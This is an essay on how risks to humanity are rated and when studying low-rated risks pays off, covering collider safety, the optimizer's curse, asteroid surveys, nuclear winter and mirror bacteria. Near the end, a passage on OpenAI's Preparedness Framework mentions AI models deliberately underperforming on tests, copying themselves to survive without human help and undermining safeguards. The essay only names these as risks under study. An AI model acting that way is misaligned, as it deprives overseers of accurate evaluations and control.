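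This evidence supports the first guess much better than the second. Most rounding errors leave a paper's conclusion intact, and retraction rates do not measure how often a flawed safety argument conceals a real danger. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the reported one in a billion would only double. Ord and his colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use for this chance. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even with a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that reported figures should be taken at face value, the one in a billion would rise to about one in 10 million.

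### The collider and the stars

Before the RHIC particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists asked whether it could produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential study used about 30 steps to estimate that the chance was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

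The safety argument relied on the fact that violent natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the visible stars. Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in it. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk from colliders was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the correction revealed no extra danger.

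When Ord and his colleagues wrote, CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent. They knew of no substantive argument for a figure that low, and thought the safety report should not be the final word. According to a correction at the end of Ronald Bailey's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* (2008) in the magazine Reason, Ord put the overall chance of disaster between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. That is 6,500 to 650,000 expected deaths.

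The physicists replied with evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) explains that some cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the LHC's collisions. Bailey found this decisive because natural collisions amount to more than 10 million LHC-like experiments every second.

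The comparison is imperfect because whatever a cosmic ray creates moves fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while a collider could create something slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap what cosmic rays create. If tiny black holes could consume a planet quickly, they would also have consumed these stars, which astronomers can still see.

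That evidence lowers the reported number, and it also reduces the chance of disaster if part of the theory is wrong, because the stars still exist whether or not physicists are right about how black holes behave. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the prediction that black holes evaporate, while the 2008 report relied on cosmic rays instead. Giddings and Mangano kept evaporation as one of three layers in their argument. If each of three arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion, but it stays closer to 1 in 1,000 if a single mistake could undermine them all.

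*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano also mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A figure that small adds little reassurance, because the chance of a mistake in deriving it is far larger.

At the same conference, he objected that Ord could claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of error about anything. In their paper, Ord and his colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way this could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Physicists had at least described possible ways for the collider to destroy the world. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence about who was right, because a safe run was 99.99 percent likely even at Ord's highest figure.

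The formula is meant for ratings that come from a calculation. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war already accounts for what scientists may have missed, so adjusting it again for flawed arguments would count the same doubt twice.

### Why the top of a list is usually too high

James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the highest estimate on a list will be too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to reach the top. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose estimates each have an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the apparent best is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the shortfall is 0.54, and if they are 3 apart, it is 0.07. The overestimate is therefore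 largest when the errors are large compared with the real differences.

On a log10 scale, a shortfall of 0.85 means that the highest-rated of three equal risks looks about seven times too large. The highest-rated of a hundred would look about 300 times too large.

The same thing happens when builders bid for contracts. The lowest bidder wins, and has probably underestimated the cost. But in *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the person choosing has not necessarily made a bad decision, though they would be mistaken to believe the estimate. If all the estimates are equally reliable, correcting them doesn't change their order, and the top one is still the best choice.

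Correcting for error can change the order of estimates when some are less reliable than others. Karnofsky argued in 2011 that a rough calculation showing a charity to be extraordinarily effective should count as weak evidence, to be combined with how effective charities usually are. He gave the example of restaurant ratings, where an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews is more impressive than 5 stars from three. GiveWell, which he co-founded, divides its estimate for one deworming programme by about 8 because the evidence depends heavily on a single trial. titotal looked for similar adjustments to ratings of existential risk and found none.

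### A simulated list of 100 threats

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulates someone ranking 100 threats to see how large such an adjustment might need to be. The true probabilities follow a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million, so one threat in ten exceeds 1 in a million, one in a hundred exceeds 1 in 100,000, and so on. The simulation multiplies each true probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. It then ranks the threats, compares the top rating with that threat's true probability, and repeats the process several thousand times.

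The top-rated threat was overrated by a median factor of more than 50,000. In one run, it appeared to have a 6.64 percent chance of wiping out humanity, but its true chance was 1 in 5 million. Many of the threats that were actually largest in that run ranked in the bottom half of the list. So titotal expects that people are vastly underestimating some threats, although even those would be unlikely to cause extinction.

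In another version, half the threats were well studied, with errors of one order of magnitude, and half were speculative, with errors of two orders of magnitude. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but the well-studied threat was actually 4 times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rated the risk from AI only 100 times as high as the risk from nuclear war. Someone who found the AI rating much less reliable could therefore reasonably put nuclear war first, though titotal does not say that Ord should.

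A commenter called dan.pandori objected that almost all the true risks lay between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, while the errors spanned about eight orders of magnitude. With so little real variation, errors were bound to dominate. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the true risks and *s* the standard deviation of the errors, both in orders of magnitude. If both follow normal curves, the highest of 100 ratings is typically about 2.46 standard deviations above the middle, and errors account for a share *s*²/(*t*² + *s*²) of that distance. The median overestimate is then about

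10^( 2.46 × *s*² / √(*t*² + *s*²) )

| Spread of true risks | Overestimate if errors are a factor of 100 | Overestimate if errors are a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2.7, as in titotal's simulation | 65,000 | 180 |
| Factor of 10 | 25,000 | 55 |
| Factor of 100 | 3,000 | 13 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 540 | 6 |

The first figure is close to titotal's result, so normal curves approximate the simulation fairly well. A factor of 2.7 seems much too small for the true spread. Proposed threats range from nuclear war to the collapse of honeybee populations, and some must be thousands of times less likely than others to end humanity. If the true spread were a factor of 100 and the errors a factor of 10 to 100, the top rating would be 13 to 3,000 times too high, or about 5 to 130 times too high with only ten threats. The argument that top ratings tend to be inflated still holds, but the factor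 of 50,000 depends on assumptions that few people have reason to accept.

In reply to the criticism, titotal reran the simulation with more widely spread risks and errors of one and a half orders of magnitude. The median overestimate was still a factor of more than 100. Another commenter pointed out that a longer list would include more extreme risks but also more chances for a huge error.

The shape of the curve is another guess. titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, war deaths and many other hazards roughly follow one. But those patterns describe how often a single hazard reaches different sizes, so they are weak evidence of how asteroids compare with AI. Even for a single hazard, the pattern may not hold for the most extreme events. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, the estimated yearly risk of extinction from war varies greatly with the type of curve, and becomes astronomically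 low for power laws fitted only to the deadliest years.

The simulation also assumes that large risks are very rare. Under titotal's power law, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1 percent is about 1 in 1,000. Someone who starts from that assumption will conclude that almost any rating of 10 percent is a mistake. Jack_S, another commenter, made this objection and added that the simulated researcher never learns anything new about a threat after rating it. He thought that many people came to worry about AI because of the arguments and later evidence. titotal suspects that early overestimates spread through a close-knit community, which would explain why different groups produce similar lists.

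titotal concludes that it would be crazy to put all one's effort into a single existential risk. As other commenters noted, that does not follow from the curse alone. If the errors are all of similar size, the highest-rated threat is still the best bet, and the case for splitting effort has to come from something else, such as diminishing returns. If the errors differ, the best bet may be a threat further down the list.

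### Moving both ends towards the middle

Statisticians correct for unreliable estimates by shrinkage, which means moving an estimate towards what is typical of its kind, by more when the estimate is less reliable. Let *r* be the log10 of a rating and *m* the log10 of a typical risk, with *t* and *s* as before. If the curves are normal, then

corrected *r* = *m* + ( *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²) ) × (*r* − *m*)

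The fraction is the share of a rating's distance from the typical risk that remains after correction. Suppose typical risks are 1 in 100,000, with a spread of one order of magnitude. For a speculative rating with an error of two orders, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. For a well-studied rating with an error of half an order, it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent.

| Rating | Error | Share of distance kept | Corrected rating |
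|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative, 1 in 10 | Factor of 100 | 20% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Well studied, 1 in 1,000 | Factor of 3 | 80% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Speculative, 1 in a billion | Factor of 100 | 20% | 1 in 630,000 |

The speculative estimate of 1 in 10 starts out a hundred times as high as the well-studied estimate of 1 in 1,000, but after correction it is only about a sixth as high. The estimate of one in a billion rises more than a thousandfold, to nearly the same value as under the flawed-argument formula. The similarity is partly due to the choice of numbers, but the reasoning behind both corrections is alike. If the argument for a very low rating may be wrong, people have to rely partly on what they would have believed without it.

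Correcting for error raises a low rating only if it is below the typical risk, which in this example is 1 in 100,000. A risk rated at 1 in 1,000, like nuclear war in Ord's table, is a hundred times lower than the top rating there but a hundred times higher than typical, so correction lowers it. It can still move up the ranking, because less reliable ratings above it fall further.

All of this depends on what size of risk is typical, which nobody has measured. A commenter called simon made this point about titotal's post, asking where the starting assumption would come from. If the true risks in the example had a spread of two orders of magnitude instead of one, the speculative 1 in 10 would fall only to 1 in 1,000 and the well-studied 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,300, so the speculative risk would still be rated higher. Shrinkage is a reason to be suspicious of an unreliable top rating, but it isn't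 enough by itself to conclude that a better-studied risk is larger.

### Probably smaller, but just as important

The corrected ratings in the table are medians, so the true risk is equally likely to be above or below them. Expected value depends on the mean, which can be much higher. If a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the midpoint on a log scale is 1 in 1,000, but the mean is about 1 in 200 because almost all of it comes from the 1 in 100 case.

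For a normal curve on a log10 scale with standard deviation *u*,

mean = median × e^(2.65*u*²)

After the correction, the speculative 1 in 10 estimate has a standard deviation of 0.89, so its mean is 8.3 times its median, or 5.3 in 10,000. The well-studied 1 in 1,000 estimate has a standard deviation of 0.45, so its mean is 1.7 times its median, or 6.8 in 10,000. The well-studied risk has a 79 percent chance of being the larger of the two, yet someone following expected value would treat them almost equally. About half of the speculative risk's mean comes from a 2 percent chance that the true risk is above 1 in 230. The one in a billion estimate has a mean of about 1 in 76,000.

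The factor of 50,000 in titotal's simulation is also a median. Under the simulation's assumptions, a threat rated at 6.64 percent has a median true risk of about 4 in 10 million but a mean of about 3 in 100,000. Even compared with the mean, the rating would be more than 2,000 times too high, but a funder who used the median instead would undervalue work on the threat by a factor of about seventy.

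Ben Garfinkel gives a simple version of the problem in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. A player uses slot machines that either always pay or never pay, but never sees the winnings. Each machine has a 10 percent chance of being one that pays. The player can look up the first machine's model number and will probably learn that it never pays. The second machine has no markings, so its chance stays at 10 percent, and the player should keep pulling its lever even though it most likely pays nothing.

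Garfinkel thinks something similar happened with existential risks. In the 1960s and 1970s, a person who heard serious experts warn about overpopulation might reasonably have put the chance that it was a major threat at 10 percent, and later evidence lowered that. Climate models and historical records have likewise let people study the danger from climate change. There is much less evidence about AI, so people's worry about it has stayed high. Garfinkel argues that a person can coherently expect clearer thinking to show that AI is not a far bigger risk than the others, and still worry about it more for now, because there is a small chance that clearer thinking would make them much more worried.

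This defence works only if the 10 percent is a sensible starting point. A commenter expected closer inspection to lower the estimate to 1 percent or less for about 99 in 100 such worries. Even if the remaining one were certain to kill everyone, the average would be about 2 percent. The optimizer's curse also applies to the starting figure if people chose the threat because it sounded worse than the others.

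A larger dispute about averages followed Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. Bates asked 42 people how likely each of six steps towards an AI catastrophe was, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. The typical answers were 97, 73, 63, 85, 57 and 87 percent, which multiply to 18.7 percent. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by picking one person's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six together. More than half were below 3 percent, because a single low answer makes the whole product small, however high the others are.

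Bates summarised the 5,000 results with the geometric mean of the odds, which is roughly an average on a log scale, and got 1.6 percent. The ordinary mean was 9.65 percent. The Future Fund had started from 15 percent and said that a figure below 3 percent would greatly change its plans, so the choice of average decided whether the essay gave it a reason to change them.

One critic explained the objection with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, with equal probability. A player wins $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, which averages to 25 percent, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9 percent chance, and a player who relied on it would wrongly refuse the bet. The critic accepted that the geometric mean can work well for combining several people's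 forecasts of one event, but said it does not work well for deciding how to act when a range of possible chances remains. That seems right for anyone following expected value.

The way Bates mixed the answers also lowered the result. Suppose one person gives 10 percent for each of the six steps and another gives 99 percent. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Picking between their answers at random for each step lowers the average to 2.6 percent, because it treats a general disagreement about AI as six unrelated ones. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead, the ordinary mean was 17.3 percent. Mixing the answers cut that to 9.65 percent, and the choice of average then cut it to 1.6 percent.

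Bates replied that a single average leaves out what a funder most needs to know. He compared AI risk to a house with a 10 percent yearly chance of fire, where the true chance is 50 percent if a bad electrician did the wiring and 1 percent if somebody else did. An insurer who cannot find out who did the wiring has to base the premium on the 10 percent figure. But the owner should find out, because that determines whether to replace the wiring.

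## What small studies of low-rated risks have found

The homeowner can call an electrician and get an answer the same day. A few risks to whole societies have been nearly as easy to settle, but others are about as uncertain as they were forty years ago.

### Asteroids over a kilometre wide

An asteroid more than a kilometre across could cause a global catastrophe wherever it landed. When Congress in 1998 ordered NASA to search for asteroids this large, astronomers knew of about 200, or a fifth of the total, according to the magazine Astronomy (2025). *The Spaceguard Survey*, a 1992 report from a NASA workshop, had predicted that a search would most likely find none that would hit the Earth within the next century.

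The search for near-Earth asteroids was cheap by the standards of space programmes. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) reports that the agency had spent about $100 million on all such work since 1998. The programme received only $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that astronomers had by then found nearly 85 percent of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and that none of those threatened the Earth within the next century. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 of that size as found and estimates that 50 remain undiscovered.

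A short calculation shows how much the search lowered the risk rating. The council gives an average near-Earth asteroid a 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth each year, and estimated that about 940 of them were over a kilometre wide. For someone who knew none of their orbits, the chance of an impact in the next century was

940 × 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ × 100 = about 1 in 6,600

Each time astronomers find an asteroid and calculate that it will miss Earth, they can remove it from the total risk of an impact. With 50 asteroids left, that risk is about 1 in 125,000, or nineteen times lower.

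The council also estimated that expected deaths from asteroids of all sizes fell from more than 1,000 a year before the search to 91 a year once it was 85 percent complete. Part of that fall came from new modelling of how many mid-sized asteroids exist and how much damage their tsunamis would do. Other work suggested a higher risk. In 1908 an explosion in the air flattened at least 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest, and newer simulations suggested that a smaller asteroid than people had assumed could have caused it. If so, such events happen every few hundred years instead of every 2,000.

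The search also changed how comets ranked among the dangers from space. Those that take more than 200 years to go round the Sun had accounted for less than 1 percent of the danger. If they caused 10 of the original 1,000 expected deaths a year, they would make up about a tenth of the total after the search, although they were no more dangerous than before. The council expected that they might dominate the remaining danger once astronomers had found most asteroids over 140 metres wide.

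The budget then grew tenfold, from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, although someone following the highest-first rule might have cut it. Congress had told NASA in 2005 to find 90 percent of the asteroids over 140 metres wide by 2020, but at first provided no new money for the search. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the agency had found about 45 percent by April 2025. NEO Surveyor, a new space telescope for finding them, will cost $1.6 billion and should launch in 2028. The audit also cites a poll in which six in ten Americans called asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA, and this public support may explain the spending better than the risk rating does.

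The council attributed roughly half of the 91 expected deaths a year to asteroids under a kilometre wide, or about 4,500 deaths over a century. Even if NEO Surveyor allowed people to prevent all of them at no further cost, each life saved would cost about $360,000. American regulators would consider that a bargain. But if each person saved lived another 40 years, the cost would be $9,000 per year of life, ninety times the figure that Karnofsky cited for malaria nets. The first search was cheap enough to justify easily, but the case for NEO Surveyor depends much more on what else the money could do.

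### A 3 percent chance of impact

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact that size could devastate a city but would not threaten humanity. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe how observatories around the world tracked it. The chance of an impact passed 1 percent in late January, and on 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first formal warning about an asteroid.

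On 18 February, NASA (2025) put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 3.1 percent, the highest it had ever recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. The next day it lowered the estimate to 1.5 percent. Soon afterwards, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* put the chance at 0.004 percent.

The European Space Agency said while the figure was still rising that it expected this rise and fall (ESA, 2025), so the pattern need not mean that the early figures were mistaken. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, and that the Earth lies on that line. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1 percent. Better observations might shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths with the Earth still on it, which raises the chance to 3 percent. Further observations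 will probably shorten it to a stretch that leaves the Earth out, and the chance drops to zero. If the 3 percent figures are accurate, about 97 in 100 such alarms should end with the asteroid ruled out as a threat.

The asteroid could still hit the Moon. NASA put the chance at 1.7 percent in February 2025 and raised it to 4.3 percent after later observations. An impact would not have endangered people on the ground, but it could have affected satellites and astronauts. By the time NASA raised the estimate, the asteroid was too faint for telescopes on the ground, which would not see it again until 2028.

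Astronomers found two dates in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope could measure its position against enough background stars. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the figures before and after, measured along one axis near the Earth:

| | Predicted position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before | −269,000 km | 23,000 km |
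| After | −280,610 km | 720 km |

To hit the Moon, the asteroid would have to pass between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A normal curve with the earlier figures has 4.2 percent of its area in that range, close to the published 4.3 percent. With the new figures, the nearest edge of the range is 28 standard deviations from the mean. The asteroid will miss the centre of the Moon by about 22,900 km. De Wit and colleagues also ruled out any impact with the Earth in the next hundred years.

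The new position was only half a standard deviation from the old prediction. The earlier estimate had been sound and its margin of error realistic. Two observing sessions with an existing telescope cut that margin by a factor of 32 and gave the answer two years early. Anyone considering a mission to deflect the asteroid could drop the idea before spending much on it.

### Forty years of nuclear winter

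Astronomers can measure the paths of asteroids, but researchers who study nuclear winter have to predict how cities would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. If enough soot got above the weather, it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world.

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated that a large nuclear war could lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Two years later, a National Research Council committee's central estimate of the smoke from such a war was 180 million tonnes, but it thought the amount could be anywhere from 20 to 650 million. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic climate model and found much milder cooling, which people began to call nuclear autumn.

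Kuwait's oil well fires in 1991 were an imperfect test of the nuclear winter theory, because scattered oil fires differ from a burning city. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia, but it stayed low and the effects were mostly local. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in Canada did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight heated the soot and lifted it about 10 kilometres higher within two months. This supported one step of the theory but did not show how much soot a burning city would produce.

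The modern dispute is mainly about how much soot from a nuclear war would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere and found that the world would cool by about 1.25°C. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory put the same amount of soot at a similar height in their own climate model and got similar cooling. But when they also simulated the fires, most of the soot stayed in the lower atmosphere, where rain soon removed it.

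Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn. Reisner's group answered that adding fuel made little difference. In 2020 a team at another American weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, found that either side could be right, depending on how densely the fuel was packed. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Those figures depend on the soot reaching the upper atmosphere.

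Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence on the environmental effects of nuclear war. Their 2025 report did not settle on one estimate. It found large gaps in knowledge at every stage, from the fires to the effects on food, and recommended more research, including systematic comparisons between models. The United Nations has appointed its own scientific panel, which is due to report in 2027.

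This research has been fairly inexpensive. One of the larger private grants, from Open Philanthropy in 2017, was about $3 million. Mikhail Gorbachev later named the early models as one of his reasons for seeking cuts in nuclear weapons, though he had many others. The rival groups now broadly agree about what a given amount of soot would do once it is high in the atmosphere, so the most important question is how much would get there. After forty years of work, the two sides still don't agree on a rating. A survey of how much there is to burn in modern cities might do more to change that than another climate simulation, which would probably do little.

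### A danger that nobody had rated

Proteins and DNA can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, and nobody has made one. Ord's table doesn't list mirror bacteria, so someone using it to set a budget would have had no reason to look into them.

The idea that mirror bacteria could be dangerous dates back to at least 1992. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* at a National Academies workshop, quotes a letter to *Science* from that year, which warned that mirror life might be immune to attack from normal life and advised anyone hoping to create life to "consider these matters in detail before getting started". In 2010, a WIRED article pointed out that mirror organisms would have no predators or diseases to keep their numbers down. The next event in Smith's history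 is a working group in 2024.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in Science alongside the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*. They concluded that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread through the environment with little to stop them. They wrote that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerged. Several of the scientists had previously hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the group's assessment, according to a forum post announcing the report.

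The warning had quick effects. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, took the milder step of adding the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In February 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) published questions and answers on mirror life. According to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026), the WHO considered catastrophic harm plausible and wanted clear limits on self-replicating mirror organisms, but supported continued work on useful mirror molecules. In July 2026 RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* proposed a national policy to prevent anyone from creating mirror organisms. It cites experts who think mirror life could become possible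 within a few decades.

Much of the disagreement since then has been about where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on them, argued in Nature in 2025 that this research shouldn't be halted over a danger he considered distant. Others want to restrict some of the earlier steps too, since a ban on the last step might come too late. A National Academies workshop covered the possible benefits and the risks, and discussed which technical milestones might need rules.

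The support from so many institutions is weaker evidence than it appears. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which exists to address this risk, asked the National Academies to hold the workshop, and Open Philanthropy supported both the fund and the original assessment. Nobody can test the main conclusion directly without making the feared organism. There is still no agreed probability to use in ranking the risk.

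Funders could act without a precise estimate of the risk because they would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria. They could still fund work on mirror molecules, which offers most of the foreseeable medical benefit. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance that making mirror bacteria would kill everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so a funder could think the working group was probably wrong and still refuse to fund the project. The decision would be much harder if the same work were about to cure a common disease.

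### Keeping a place for unknown risks

The working group came 32 years after the letter in Science. Some organisations have tried to shorten such delays by reserving some of their work for risks they rate as low or cannot rate at all.

The WHO used to publish a short list of diseases that needed urgent research. From 2018 the list included "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease. In 2024 it switched to assessing whole families of pathogens. More than 200 scientists reviewed 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria, covering 1,652 pathogens, and rated each family's risk of causing an international emergency as high, medium or low. They considered how easily the pathogens spread, how severe the illness is, and whether vaccines and treatments exist. New evidence on any of these can raise or lower a family's rating.

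The scientists also chose "prototype" pathogens, which researchers can study to learn about the rest of a family. Some of these belong to families that are not rated high-risk. Researchers hope that a vaccine method developed for one virus will work for an undiscovered relative.

Studying a low-rated risk has helped at least once. MERS, a coronavirus disease discovered in 2012, has killed fewer than a thousand people, so a ranking of diseases by deaths would have put it near the bottom. While working on a MERS vaccine, American researchers found a change that holds one of the virus's proteins in a stable shape. In January 2020 they applied the same change to the new coronavirus, and several of the main Covid-19 vaccines used it. The research didn't change the low rating for MERS, but it helped against a different disease.

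OpenAI made a similar provision in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. It had three "tracked" categories, which were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For these, the company tests its models and requires safeguards once their abilities pass set thresholds. It also had five "research" categories for possible dangers that did not yet qualify:

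- working independently for long periods
- deliberately underperforming on tests
- copying itself and surviving without human help
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

To become a tracked category, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not already do the same harm without advanced AI. The harm also had to be immediate or impossible to repair. For the research categories, OpenAI committed to working on descriptions of how the harm might happen and ways to test for it.

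This is better than ignoring such risks, but a risk must be measurable to leave the lower category. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests is dangerous because it is hard to measure, so that risk could stay there for as long as nobody has a good test. The research categories mark such risks as needing study, as Deisler wanted the EPA to do, but OpenAI decides how much to spend on them and when to move them up. The WHO can recommend research on a neglected family but has little money to pay for it.

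### False alarms and forgotten studies

People remember studies that uncovered a danger more readily than studies that found nothing. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He and two other Los Alamos physicists, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, reported in 1946 that the reaction would always lose energy faster than it produced it. Earlier calculations had already reassured their colleagues, who went ahead with the first test in 1945. The reviews of particle colliders also found no danger, and they didn't stop any experiments.

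A study can be worth paying for even if it would usually come back negative, as in the earlier example of risks A and B. A funder who pays for many such studies should expect most of them to change nothing. A few famous successes therefore cannot show whether the whole effort was worthwhile. A fair test would need a list of studies chosen before anyone knew the results.

NASA's Sentry system automatically publishes a list of every known asteroid that might hit the Earth in the next hundred years, so the record includes the alarms that came to nothing. Micheli and colleagues note that alerts at the lowest level of concern happen a few times a year. Only two asteroids in two decades have reached an impact chance of around 3 percent. One was Apophis in late 2004, and astronomers dismissed that threat within days after finding older images of it. Responding to these alarms took few resources,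 because it mainly meant looking again.

Acting on an alarm can do much more harm than a small study. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic followed, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread.

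Follow-up work also takes scarce time and equipment. As 2024 YR4 faded, astronomers needed some of the world's largest telescopes, which they could have used for other research. New surveys will find hundreds of thousands more near-Earth objects, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), so astronomers may have to decide which alarms to follow up. A programme can also continue after it has stopped finding much. NASA's auditors criticised a five-year, $6.5 million grant in the 2010s to an asteroid survey whose ability to detect new objects had declined steeply. In biosecurity, specialists are the scarce resource, as Coefficient Giving's critics have complained.

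A report on a biological danger may give someone the idea of causing it. Asteroid research mostly avoids this problem, because nobody can steer an asteroid at the Earth after reading about one. The post announcing the mirror bacteria report acknowledged that the information could itself be hazardous. The problem is serious enough that RAND researchers have written a separate guide to it, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). But laboratories cannot avoid a danger that nobody has told them about. The case for speaking up seems strong for mirror bacteria, which some scientists were openly hoping to create. It would be weaker for a danger that only a malicious person would want to bring about.

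The table sets out the cases in which people studied a particular risk.

| Risk | Rating before | Study and cost | Rating after | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km hitting the Earth within a century | About 1 in 6,600 | Telescope search, about $100 million by 2014 | About 1 in 125,000 | Searched for smaller asteroids on a larger budget |
| 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth in 2032 | 3.1% at its peak | About three months of observations | 0.004%, later ruled out | Withdrew the warning |
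| 2024 YR4 hitting the Moon in 2032 | 4.3% | Two visits by the Webb telescope | Ruled out | Needed no further action |
| Nuclear winter | Disputed, with smoke estimates from 20 to 650 million tonnes in 1985 | Four decades of modelling, including a grant of about $3 million | Still disputed | Commissioned more reviews |
| Mirror bacteria | None | A working group's time, partly at Open Philanthropy's expense | Possible catastrophe, with no agreed probability | Several funders refused to support their creation |
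| A bomb igniting the atmosphere | Unknown in 1942 | Calculations by a few physicists | Practically zero | Carried on as planned |
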